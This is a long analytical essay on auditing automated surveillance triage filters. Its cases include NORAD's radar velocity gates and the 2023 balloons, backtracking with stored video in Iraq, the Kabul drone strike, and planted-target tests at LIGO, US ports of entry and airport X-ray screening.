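Cheap storage strengthens the privacy objection to retention. Most discarded video shows people unconnected to any target going to work, visiting relatives or hanging out washing. If the agency keeps the video, someone could later use it to find out where any resident of the area had been on a given day, which deletion would prevent.

In 2020 Baltimore's police used aircraft to film about 90% of the city by day and kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as roughly a single pixel, and officers consulted the images only after serious crimes. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court held that looking up people's movements in those images was a search under the Fourth Amendment, and that the programme was probably unconstitutional. The judges were concerned that the police could reconstruct anyone's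 past movements, which is also the purpose of keeping all raw sensor data for a set period. The ruling doesn't protect people filmed by a drone in a foreign war, but they have the same interest in not having such a record kept.

The usual reply is that the agency should encrypt each day's recordings and have a body outside the analysts' chain of command hold the key. An analyst who wants footage must name an incident, a place and a period, and a log records what the analyst opened. When the retention period ends, the key-holder destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including any that someone forgot to delete.

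The short window is the stronger of these protections. A later government can change the rules about who may open an archive, and a thief can ignore them, but neither can open deleted data. Sealing the data is still worthwhile until they are deleted. Because the data serve two purposes, an agency can hold the full record for weeks and keep only the random 1% for a year or more. That sample contains too few consecutive minutes to trace anyone's movements.

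The audit itself intrudes slightly on privacy, because reviewers watch 1,000 or 10,000 clips a week that nobody would otherwise have seen. The agency can hide each clip's exact location from the reviewers and forbid any other use of what they see.

Deletion can also harm the people in the video. After a strike on the wrong house, footage that the filter discarded may be the only evidence that children were playing in the yard that morning. A family's complaint can easily take more than 30 days to reach the force responsible, so the hold on that footage should begin at the time of the strike, not when the complaint arrives.

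## What does a second search after an incident find?

Most stored sensor data stays unopened until something goes wrong, such as a bombing or another agency's report of an aircraft that nobody tracked. Analysts then go back through whatever recordings they still have. Because the incident narrows the search, they find each miss with far less viewing than a random audit requires. Suppose a bomb explodes in view of a drone's camera, and analysts watch the six hours of discarded video before the blast, or 360 one-minute clips. If three clips show a man burying the bomb, the analysts have watched two hours of video per miss. In the worked example, a random sample of all the discards requires 408 hours of viewing per miss.

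The best-documented search of this kind involved radar.

### The speed setting that hid the balloons

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Two days later General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD, told reporters that other Chinese balloons had approached or crossed the United States before without NORAD detecting them. Erickson (2023) published the transcript in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* and counted four earlier balloons, three from Donald Trump's first term and one from early in Joe Biden's. Intelligence agencies identified them afterwards from other sources and told NORAD. VanHerck called the failure to detect them a "domain awareness gap".

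NORAD's filters were part of the reason. Birds, rain, dust and road traffic all reflect radar pulses, and most of them move slowly. Operators therefore set a minimum speed, called a velocity gate, and the system hides anything slower. Controllers can adjust or remove the gates from their consoles, as Venable (2024) explains in *NORAD's Surveillance Capabilities and Responsiveness Are Sound*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

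A radar can measure an object's speed from the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency caused by the object's motion. The shift is 2v/λ, where v is the speed toward or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 23 centimetres, typical of long-range air surveillance, an airliner approaching at 250 metres a second shifts the echo by about 2,170 hertz. A balloon drifting straight toward the radar at 25 metres a second shifts it by about 217 hertz. If the balloon drifts at 60 degrees to the beam, the shift halves to about 109 hertz, the same as for a truck approaching at 45 kilometres an hour, so a gate that hides the truck because of its Doppler shift also hides the balloon. Software can also calculate speed from how far an echo moves between sweeps. This avoids the angle problem, but the balloon is still among the slow objects.

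A velocity gate is a triage threshold based on speed instead of a model's score. NORAD's settings aren't public, but its Canadian deputy commander, Lieutenant General Alain Pelletier, told members of parliament that NORAD had cued its sensors to detect long-range aircraft and had worked on detecting cruise missiles (House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence, *NDDN Committee Meeting*, 2023). Both fly fast, so its velocity gates suited them.

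Glesby and Lackenbauer (2025), in *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America*, cite a Pentagon briefing for the figure that NORAD did not routinely analyse up to 98% of its raw radar data. Nearly all of the unanalysed data presumably came from birds and weather, and the percentage would be about the same whether the data included no balloons or fifty.

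Later that year, VanHerck said more bluntly that NORAD's radars could pick up the balloon, "but we were filtering out that data", according to NBC News Clone's *Chinese spy balloon exposed gaps in U.S. ability to detect threats*. That site rewrites NBC's reports, so it is a poor source for exact words, but the remark agrees with what he and Pelletier said on the record in February.

### Three more objects in three days

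Pelletier told the committee that after the balloon appeared, NORAD went back over its data and lowered the gates to pick up slower objects with weaker echoes. Fighters then shot down three more objects on three consecutive days, none of which turned out to be a threat.

| Date and place, February 2023 | What pilots and officials described | What it probably was | Missiles fired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
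| 10th, off northern Alaska | A grey cylinder the size of a small car, at 40,000 feet | Never identified; no debris found | 1 |
| 11th, Yukon | A cylinder with a package hanging on a wire, at about 40,000 feet | Perhaps a hobby balloon; no debris found | 1 |
| 12th, Lake Huron | An octagonal object trailing strings, at about 20,000 feet | Probably a weather balloon; searchers recovered a module from the shore | 2 |

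The hobby balloon belonged to the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade. It cost less than $100 and was on its seventh trip around the world when it sent its last signal off south-western Alaska, on a path toward the Yukon. Glesby and Lackenbauer call the balloon the most compelling explanation. The club said there wasn't enough evidence to tell, according to Task & Purpose's *After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups*.

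The new gates may not account for all three detections, because operators were also on heightened alert, as VanHerck says in a second transcript, from Erickson (2023), in *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, also said in DefenseScoop's *NORAD adjusts radar 'gates' to sharpen detection of anomalous objects* (2023) that "we're seeing more" partly "because we're looking for more". The gates and the level of alert changed in the same week, so we can't tell from the detections how much each contributed. Replaying January's radar recordings through February's gates would separate the two effects, because nobody was on alert for balloons when the radars made those recordings.

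Even with the radar gates lowered during the alert, officials nearly dismissed a real object. On 11 February NORAD sent F-15s and a tanker to look for a slow contact near the Montana border. The fighters couldn't find it before dark, the radar operators lost it, and officials recorded it as an anomaly. Hours later, radars picked up an intermittent contact farther east, probably the same object, which F-16s shot down over Lake Huron the next afternoon.

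### What the wider search cost

The four missiles cost between $400,000 and $470,000 each, depending on the source, or $1.6 million to $1.9 million in total. Yukon News reported that the search for debris in the Yukon, which found nothing, was projected to cost the Canadian forces more than 2.66 million Canadian dollars beyond normal pay and equipment. These two items total more than 3.5 million US dollars. That excludes the flights over the three days, which involved F-35s, F-22s, F-15s, F-16s, Canadian CF-18s, tankers and a radar aircraft.

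All three objects were flying without transponders, and officials said they were at heights that airliners use. Venable disputes the danger, saying the balloons were nowhere near busy routes and the pilots could readily see they were harmless. VanHerck said the pilots could hardly describe objects they were passing at hundreds of miles an hour. Even if the officials were right about the risk to aircraft, that risk would more clearly justify identifying the objects than firing at them.

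Lowering the gates creates lasting extra work for operators. Pelletier warned that it would produce more false contacts, such as birds and perhaps windblown dust. NORAD was already sorting through unknown objects. The one over the Yukon was the 23rd it had tracked in the first six weeks of that year, according to a memo to the prime minister obtained by CTV News (2023).

NORAD now detects about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week, or more than 600 a year, Task & Purpose reports. It intercepts Russian military aircraft only six or seven times a year on average, so it could not send fighters after every balloon. Instead, staff look up the tracks on websites where hobbyists post their balloons' positions. One April they matched an unknown contact to a balloon this way without sending up any aircraft, and the balloon's owner confirmed when and where he had launched it. Operators can tolerate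 a lower threshold much more easily when they can dismiss false alarms with little effort.

### Was the surveillance sound?

Venable argues that the failure over the Chinese balloon in 2023 was political. American agencies tracked the balloon from its launch in China and warned NORAD on 27 January. The next day, NORAD's Alaskan radars picked it up and fighters intercepted it. In his account, the president and the defence secretary then let it finish its mission before having it shot down.

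Venable has a good case about that balloon. The warning came a day ahead, and the radars found the balloon once their operators knew where to look. But his argument depends on the warning, so it doesn't explain the four earlier balloons, which NORAD learned about only afterwards. He also says that American satellites follow these balloons from launch until the end of their working lives, which is hard to reconcile with agencies identifying four of them after the fact. The agencies may have only recently learned how to track them. At the Canadian hearing, a member of parliament cited American statements that the intelligence community had developed its tracking techniques the year before.

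Better signals intelligence therefore led to the discovery, and an audit of what the gates had hidden played no part. A random audit would probably not have worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gates hid 1,000 slow tracks a day, and that ten of the year's 365,000 came from one surveillance balloon. Reviewers would have to examine about 95,000 tracks for a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. They would then have to recognise it as something other than a weather balloon.

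An independent source can also support a rough estimate of recall, which is rarely available for a military sensor. NORAD detected none of the four balloons that the agencies identified. If the agencies' list was complete and wasn't limited to balloons NORAD had missed, that result is compatible with a true recall of up to about 53%. The range is wide, but it excludes the 90% that a commander might have assumed.

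Nobody has said publicly what NORAD found when it searched its older data. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, said at the 12 February briefing that knowing the objects' characteristics might let officials look back at instances they had overlooked. Pelletier reported that radar data showed two of the three objects entering Alaska from the Pacific, but that NORAD could not trace any of the three to its origin.

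### Running the recording backwards in Iraq

Analysts searching for bomb-layers in Iraq used recordings made for the purpose. From 2006 the US Army flew Constant Hawk, a set of cameras on a small aircraft that photographed a large part of a city about once or twice a second. When a bomb exploded, analysts found the place in the stored images and played them in reverse until they saw a car stop there. They followed the car back to where it came from, then forward to where it went after the bomb was in place. The Air Force did something similar with recordings from its E-8 Joint STARS aircraft, whose radar tracks moving vehicles.

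Tracing a car is difficult because, at about half a metre per pixel, it is nine pixels long and one white saloon looks like another. The analyst may start following the wrong car whenever the right one passes under a bridge or between tall buildings, or stops among others at a junction. With a 2% chance of error at each of 30 such points, the analyst ends up at the right house 55% of the time. Radar tracking has bigger gaps. If the beam returns to an area once a minute, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves more than 800 metres between passes. The radar also loses any vehicle that stops.

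The search may also start from the wrong car. A bomb can lie under a road for two days, and if 40 cars stopped nearby in that time, tracing them all perfectly would lead to 40 addresses, only one of them the bomb-layer's. Soldiers would need other evidence, such as an informant or an intercepted call, to identify the right one. An address that came up after several explosions would be much stronger evidence.

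Officers and contractors claimed that these methods led troops to safe houses and bomb workshops. That's plausible, but the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. Officials liked to quote figures for Task Force ODIN, the Army unit that operated Constant Hawk along with armed drones and other aircraft. The Army credited the unit with killing more than 2,000 suspected insurgents in about a year. Most of those deaths presumably resulted from live surveillance, in which crews watched people dig and then attacked them, so the total doesn't measure what the recordings contributed.

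Bomb attacks in Iraq fell steeply from mid-2007, but in the same months the United States sent about 30,000 extra troops, Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda, and the largest Shia militia declared a ceasefire. Judging the tracing itself would require the number of explosions under the cameras, the number analysts traced to a building, and what soldiers found when they went in. The Army has not published those figures. They would be simple to collect, because every trace starts from an explosion that somebody has already logged.

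### The Kabul strike

An American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a family's courtyard on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Crews had followed the car for about eight hours, believing it carried explosives for another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

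In this case people, not software, had watched the video first, as it came in live. The military at first defended the strike, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The evidence against it came largely from outside the military. New York Times reporters interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and obtained security-camera footage from his office, which showed him loading containers of water. A week after their article appeared, the military admitted that the strike had been a mistake.

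Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike, including the drone video, and presented his findings in November 2021. He found mistakes in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no violation of law. He also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though he said this was "100 percent not obvious" and that a viewer had to be looking for it. He recommended, among other things, that someone in the strike cell have the job of challenging the others' interpretation.

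People saw the video differently the second time because they already knew the outcome. Containers that had looked like explosives now looked like water, and a few pixels in the courtyard looked like a child. The relevant video had been on a screen all day, so a search of only the discarded data would have found nothing wrong. An audit of a triage filter therefore also needs to examine the data the filter kept.

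Said's full report remains classified, and the public has only his summary of what the video shows. In 2023 the Times reported, from records it had sued to obtain, that within minutes of the strike analysts had raised the possibility of civilian deaths.

### How to re-screen

The three cases suggest how to run such a search so that it says something about the filter, as well as about the incident.

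Before anyone opens the footage, the agency should write down what happened, where and when, what the target looked like, how far back to search and what will count as a find. Otherwise analysts tend to keep extending the search until they find something suspicious, which they almost always will on a busy street.

Analysts run the old filter on the stored data, with the same model and threshold that were in use on the day of the incident. The results should match the original log. If they don't, the log is wrong or storage has altered the data, and the agency has to resolve that before testing anything else. If they do match, the log shows whether the filter or a person missed the target. A new model would help only if the filter missed it. If the sensor never recorded the place, the filter didn't cause the miss, and the agency needs to look at where the sensor was flying.

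Next, the auditors change one thing at a time, such as the threshold, the model or the description of what to look for. They run each changed filter on the incident and on at least a week of ordinary discards, and people check everything it newly flags. NORAD changed its gates and alert level together, on live data, so nobody could count what each change had added.

Suppose the incident involved a launcher under netting, which appears in four of the 40 misses in the worked example. The figures below are invented, except that the lower threshold uses the earlier assumption that the 20,000 highest-scored discards include 30 of the 40 misses.

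| Change to the filter | Extra clips flagged | Incident clips found (of 4) | Other misses found (of 36) | Hours to check | Hours per other miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| Lower threshold | 20,000 | 1 | 29 | 333 | 11 |
| Model retrained on netted launchers | 5,000 | 4 | 8 | 83 | 10 |
| Rule for trucks under netting on that road | 50 | 4 | 0 | 1 | n/a |

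The rule for that road finds all four clips in an hour, but it finds nothing else and would fail as soon as the launcher took another road. The lower threshold finds three quarters of all the misses, but it would have caught only one of the four clips that prompted the search. An agency in a hurry to show that "this can't happen again" might well choose the rule, because it does best when judged only by the incident.

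The four incident clips shouldn't count as finds, because the agency already knew about them and may have used them to retrain the model. Testing on a different week would be fairer still. If the retrained model finds 12 misses in the week it learned from and two in a different week, most of its apparent improvement came from memorising one launcher or one stretch of road.

Counting false alarms over the whole week is just as important. A new model could have 98% precision on the incident footage and still flag 50,000 empty clips elsewhere, because the incident footage contains a target and almost none of the rest does.

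### When the answer is already known

Once people know how something turned out, they find it hard to imagine not knowing. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them the outcome. The people he told judged that outcome more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

Lung cancer screening is a closer parallel to video review. In a Mayo Clinic programme that regularly X-rayed smokers' chests, radiologists went back over earlier films of patients who had since developed lung cancer. Muhm and colleagues reported in 1983 that 45 of 50 tumours in the outer part of the lung were visible on those films. Few people would conclude that the radiologists should have caught 90% of them sooner. Someone who knows where a tumour later grew can see a faint shadow there, but the same film has dozens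 of other faint shadows that never became tumours.

An agency can measure how much hindsight helps a second search by mixing the incident clip into several hundred ordinary ones and showing them to analysts who haven't heard about the incident. If 3 of 20 analysts notice the target, the original viewer's miss was ordinary, and the remedy is a better display or a second viewer. If 18 notice it, something went wrong with that viewer or that shift. Twenty analysts give only a rough estimate, since 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, but that's enough to tell these two situations apart. Nothing that Said presented publicly indicates that anyone ran such a test on the Kabul video.

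An old model gives a clip the same score before and after an incident. People introduce hindsight bias when they choose the new threshold, write the new search and decide which results are real. Reviewers who know that a search is for launchers under camouflage nets will report more of them, and will mistake some haystacks for launchers.

### Failures that came to light

An incident search can examine only the misses that somebody learned about, and those are not a random sample. Suppose 20 of the week's 40 misses show men laying bombs and the other 20 show couriers carrying money. Explosions later expose 30% of the bomb-layers, and arrests expose 5% of the couriers. The agency would know about six missed bomb-layers and one missed courier. It would conclude that 86% of its misses involve bomb-layers, when the true figure is 50%, and retrain its model on that basis. The next year's incidents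 might well reveal fewer missed bomb-layers, while the filter missed couriers as often as before.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how well the filter works. It can fall because the software improved, because the enemy planted fewer bombs, or because the enemy did something that nobody noticed. The count of missed balloons is unreliable too. Because another kind of sensor could detect them, NORAD knows about four balloons that it missed, but the count leaves out any that escaped both the radars and the intelligence agencies.

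Each correction also tunes the filter to the failure that prompted it. NORAD spent decades tuning its radars for fast aircraft and missed slow balloons. An opponent who reads the newspapers knows that NORAD now looks for slow objects at high altitude, and can choose something else. A random sample of discards doesn't have this weakness, but a sample of practical size will find only the more common failures. An agency can sensibly use both, learning from incidents what to look for and from the random sample whether it's common.

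Whether anyone searches for a miss also depends partly on who it harmed. When a bomb kills soldiers, their own army has the recordings and a strong reason to review them. When a strike kills civilians, as in Kabul or at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, the people who know most about what happened have no access to the video. Reporters reached the Ahmadi family's courtyard in Kabul within days, but in a village that no reporter can visit, the recording's retention period may end before anyone asks to see it.

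## What do planted targets show?

A tester who plants a target doesn't have to wait for an incident, but what the result proves depends on where the target entered.

A tester can park a real vehicle where a drone will fly over it. This tests everything from the camera to the analyst, including whether the camera was pointing the right way. A tester can also alter the data before the triage software receives it, by adding a vehicle to the raw video or a simulated echo to a radar signal. That tests the software and the analyst. Or the tester can add a clip with a known target to the queue of clips the software has already flagged, which tests only the analyst.

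| Where the target enters | What the test covers | What the test leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In front of the sensor | Sensor, software and analyst | Which of them failed, unless the agency logs each clip's score |
| In the raw data, before the software | Software and analyst | Whether the sensor would have recorded a real target as clearly |
| In the queue, after the software | Analyst | Everything about the software |

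Where a planted target enters the system would have mattered to NORAD before 2023. If a trainer had drawn a symbol for a slow balloon on a controller's console, it would have appeared regardless of the radar's velocity gates. A single slow echo fed into the radar's receiver would have been filtered out, which would have shown that the gates hid balloons, but someone would first have had to think of testing for a balloon.

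Testing the model by itself isn't enough either. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes a target-detection algorithm from a complete system like Project Maven. If other software shrinks the video before the model receives it, testing the model on full-size images won't reveal the loss.

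### Thirty planted, thirty found

Suppose testers plant 30 launchers and all 30 reach the screen. By the rule of three, the software's miss rate could still be as high as 3/30, or about 10%. A filter that misses one launcher in 20 would pass this test about one time in five. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 300 launchers without a miss.

This is still far less work than a random audit, which rarely turns up a target. In the worked example, a random audit needs 1,225 hours of viewing to support a recall of at least 90%. Thirty planted launchers support the same recall, and someone can read the result from a log in minutes.

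The audit's 90% covers whatever was really there, while the planted-target test's 90% covers only launchers like the 30 it used, in the same surroundings and weather. If the testers parked all 30 on open sand at noon, they learned nothing about launchers under trees at dusk. The 40 misses in the worked example could all be launchers under netting, and a test with only uncovered launchers would not reveal that.

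Varying the targets helps less than it seems to. Five kinds of vehicle on three backgrounds, by day and by night, make 30 combinations. If one target is planted for each and all 30 are found, the 10% limit applies only to the average miss rate across the mixture. One find is almost no evidence of how often the algorithm misses tankers in a town at night. Testing every combination to the same standard takes 900 targets.

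Conditions can greatly affect how accurately an algorithm identifies targets. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises since 2020. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg in 2024 that, according to the corps, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow.

To estimate recall from planted targets, the agency also has to know how the opponent is deploying its launchers. Suppose tests show that the filter finds 98% of launchers in the open and 66% of those under nets. If 300 of the week's 400 launchers are in the open and 100 are under nets, the filter finds 294 and 66, for a recall of 90%. If the opponent starts covering half of its launchers, recall falls to 82%, although the filter and its test results haven't changed. Planted targets can't reveal that shift, so the agency has to learn of it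 from real data.

### LIGO's secret signals

The best-documented secret tests come from physics. Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as the merger of two black holes. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) searches for them with detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, and works with a third detector, Virgo, in Italy. Each detector has mirrors that hang kilometres apart, and a passing wave changes the distance between them by less than the width of a proton. Computers compare the measurements with predicted signals and rank the matches, and scientists study the few that stand out.

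LIGO plants a signal by pushing its mirrors. As Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) explain in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, the detector's control system responds to the push as it would to a real wave, so the push tests the instrument as well as the software. According to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014), staff have planted thousands of these signals at scheduled times and catalogued them. They also planted a few in secret. Under the rules in *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), a search might include no secret signals, and the analysts would learn whether there had been any only after they finished searching.

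In the 2007 test, the software's rules discarded a planted signal that imitated a neutron star merging with a black hole. The signal was added while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground in Louisiana. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that a rule for excluding noisy data removed that period, so the signal was absent from the main list of candidates. The analysts had always planned to check the excluded periods too, and the signal was the only candidate that stood out there, but they found it after the organisers had revealed what was planted.

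The analysts wrote that without the test they would probably have pursued the candidate anyway. That's plausible, since noise would produce such a strong match less than once in 14 years. But they were judging with hindsight, and the organiser would have learned whether they were right by waiting a little longer.

The next test took hundreds of scientists six months. Two of them, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, describe it in Nautilus. About five people had the authority to plant signals, and many senior managers knew no more than anyone else. The people who planted signals recorded them in data channels that the others had promised not to open.

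On 16 September 2010 the alert software picked out a strong signal within about a minute. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for half an hour, then sent robotic telescopes to look for a glow at the source. The search found nothing that could be linked to the signal. Over the following months, teams looked for a fault in the instruments, calculated that noise would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery, while a separate committee checked their work.

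On 14 March 2011, about 300 people met in Arcadia, California, with another 100 on video, and voted unanimously that the evidence for a signal was good enough to publish. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened an envelope and told them that the signal was fake. The analysts removed it from the data, and *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that nothing else stood out.

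The analysts thought that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the planters had simulated a neutron star and a black hole merging somewhere else. Within hours the analysts traced both errors to the planters' software, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a wrong sign for one detector, according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*. An agency whose filter misses a planted target should first check that the target was simulated correctly.

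The exercise was a good test of how several hundred people decide whether to believe something, but it was nearly worthless as a measurement of recall, because analysts can find one loud signal and still miss most of the others. GWOSC's public list, *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, gives the times of six injections in 2010, but it mixes secret signals with tests of the planting system, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the secret signals the analysts found.

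Physicists measure recall by adding simulated signals to recorded data, rerunning the search, and counting how many signals it finds at each distance. This takes little beyond computing time. *The NINJA-2 project* (2014) describes a blind test in which the organisers hid seven simulated mergers in two months of data, and the searches recovered six with high confidence. That result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%.

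Results also depend on the threshold. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, ran a modern search program over LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 and compared it with the program used at the time. At a loose threshold, where signals only just stand out from noise, the two were about equally sensitive. At a threshold of one false alarm in 7,000 years, the researchers estimate that the modern program would detect mergers about 55 times as often. This estimate is shaky because it rests on the fake signal planted in 2010, the only one available for judging the old program at that threshold.

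### Covert tests at US ports of entry

CBP, the US border agency, plants targets too by sending testers through its ports with hidden contraband, forged documents or other people's documents. Other tests cover sniffer dogs, X-ray machines, radiation detectors and checks for biological agents. In all of these tests, the planted target enters the screening process before any officer or machine has checked it.

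GAO found that CBP ran 213 such tests at land ports from fiscal 2013 to 2018, an average of about one every three years at each of the 110 ports. CBP pooled 78 of them in three comprehensive assessments, which looked for trends and weaknesses common to many ports. It left out the other 135. The table lists them by type and applies the formula behind the rule of three to each group. GAO did not publish the results because the Department of Homeland Security considered them sensitive.

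| Type of test | Tests left out | Miss rate still possible if officers passed them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forged documents and impostors | 72 | 4% |
| Dogs searching for contraband | 34 | 8% |
| Agricultural and biological agents | 11 | 24% |
| Radiation detection | 7 | 35% |
| Counter-terrorism response teams | 7 | 35% |
| X-ray and similar machines | 6 | 39% |

(The numbers add up to 137 because two tests count under two types.)

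CBP's testing division gave GAO two reasons. It sometimes had too few results to analyse, and its later document tests had produced no findings that its 2013 assessment lacked. The table partly supports the first reason, but small numbers are also why the results need pooling. A failed test at one port might be due to a tired officer, but the same failure at six ports suggests a flaw in the training or the machine. GAO replied to the second reason that officers might now be failing for different reasons, because the technology, training and threats had changed.

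After most tests, the port received only a short summary of what its officers had done, sometimes with recommendations. In January 2022 CBP adopted a policy of analysing all its covert tests in an annual report, and GAO closed its recommendation.

Covert tests can show which step fails, because the testers know exactly what was in front of the officer, dog or machine. The tests can't replace CBP's random inspections, however.

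### Threats pasted into X-rays

Airports plant far more targets than anyone else discussed here, and they add them after the sensor has captured its image. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system shows whether it had planted a threat. The frequent planted threats also keep screeners from growing used to bags that contain none.

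Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1,199,838 projected threat images shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. They also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden items past 474 of the screeners. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats were also more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this is the better evidence that performance on fakes can predict performance on real threats, at least for people.

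Screeners' scores became reasonably reliable after about 100 pictures each, meaning that at least 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences in skill. This held only if screeners missed more than a tenth of the pictures on average, because a test that nearly everyone passes doesn't separate good screeners from bad ones. For the same reason, testers learn most about a filter from targets that it sometimes misses, such as a launcher half under a tree.

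Many planted targets look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags. A screener who learns to spot the flaws will score well without getting better at finding real threats.

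A triage model could have the same problem without anyone noticing. A launcher pasted into drone video may have sharper edges than its surroundings or a shadow on the wrong side, and the model may respond to those flaws. Testers can check by pasting in civilian vans the same way. If the model flags the pasted vans more often than real ones, it is reacting to the pasting. Testers can also compare pasted launchers with a few real ones under the same conditions. If the model finds 29 of 30 pasted launchers but only 20 of 30 real ones, the pasted ones are too easy to detect.

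### Learning the test

The US Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, says in *Covert Testing* that when its officers begin to recognise the testers' methods, the testers start again with harder ones. An agency that compares results from year to year therefore needs to repeat some of the old tests, since a lower score may only mean that the new tests are harder.

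If a filter's developers add the planted clips to its training data, the filter will find similar planted targets more often, but its recall on real targets may stay the same. Testers should therefore withhold some planted targets from the developers and retire each batch once the developers have seen it.

Testing a detector on familiar behaviour may prove little about how it handles unfamiliar behaviour, as an exercise by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, shows. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes how Marines spent six days walking around a robot while engineers trained its software to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked over disguised as a fir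 tree.

The Marines were trying to beat the detector, so its eight misses in eight attempts don't measure its recall on ordinary approaches. Eight misses in typical attempts would put recall below about 31%, but the detector may well have spotted most people who simply walked up. The exercise revealed ways to fail that the engineers hadn't imagined, such as missing a man dressed as a tree, which no random sample of ordinary footage would have contained. An opponent with a reason to hide would also look for such tricks, so a test agency should hire people to look for them first.

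### Drill or real?

The most dangerous mistake is to act on a planted target as if it were real. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. NORAD later moved such tests to a separate site.

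Testing on a separate site is safe, but it only tests the copy of the software that runs there. To test the live chain, someone has to put a false target into it and be able to stop a strike. The simplest arrangement is a register of planted targets, held outside the analysts' chain of command, that an officer must consult before anyone fires. If analysts could consult it for every doubtful clip, the test would no longer be secret. LIGO's fake signal carried less risk, since the most harm it could do in the first hour was to waste time on a few telescopes.

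People can also mistake a real target for a drill. On 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers phoned the military about a hijacked airliner, the person who answered asked whether it was "real-world or exercise", because NORAD had an exercise under way. The controller settled the question within seconds, and the 9/11 Commission found that the exercise had not slowed the response.

When the first real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, LIGO's physicists suspected another fake. A member of the team that had planted a fake signal in 2010 told them that nobody had planted this one, and let them check the secret channel for planted signals. They then looked through dozens of other channels in case a disgruntled colleague had done it. The physicists had hours for these checks, but an air-defence crew with a missile on its radar does not, so a tester who plants targets must be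 on the line to the crew throughout the test.

The register of planted signals also has to last as long as the recordings. When Fong and colleagues searched LIGO's old data, their program reported two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007, eight years before the first confirmed detection of a gravitational wave. Noise would produce such a strong match less than once in a billion years. They had already excluded every planted signal on the public lists and checked LIGO's internal records for others. But a burst of noise at the moment of the supposed merger made them suspect a badly made fake, and they found the same signal in the record of the coils that push one of the Louisiana mirrors. Someone had planted the signal without listing it. It had gone unnoticed for almost 19 years because older programs ignored periods when only one detector was running.

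An unlisted planted launcher in a video archive could do more harm. Analysts who re-screened the archive years later might count it as a miss, train the next model on it, or report that an opponent had kept launchers there. LIGO's public data mark every second in which a listed planted signal was active. Video files could carry a similar marker in a field that the filter and the analysts can't read.

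## What do armed forces and intelligence agencies do now?

The Pentagon tests detection models before analysts use them, and analysts confirm or reject the detections they see. Far less is public about what the models discard. The National Academies published the fullest account of how Maven's staff tested their models, and CSIS explained how analysts use the results. Neither mentions anyone sampling the discards for review. Such reviews may happen without being reported, because much of the programme is classified and an agency has good reason not to tell opponents what its filters miss.

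### Approving a model

When Maven began in 2017, its staff had no experience testing AI, and the Pentagon had no manual for it. They got help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, two military research laboratories and several companies. According to the National Academies' case study, each vendor supplied its own test results, and Maven then retested the model on data the vendor had never seen.

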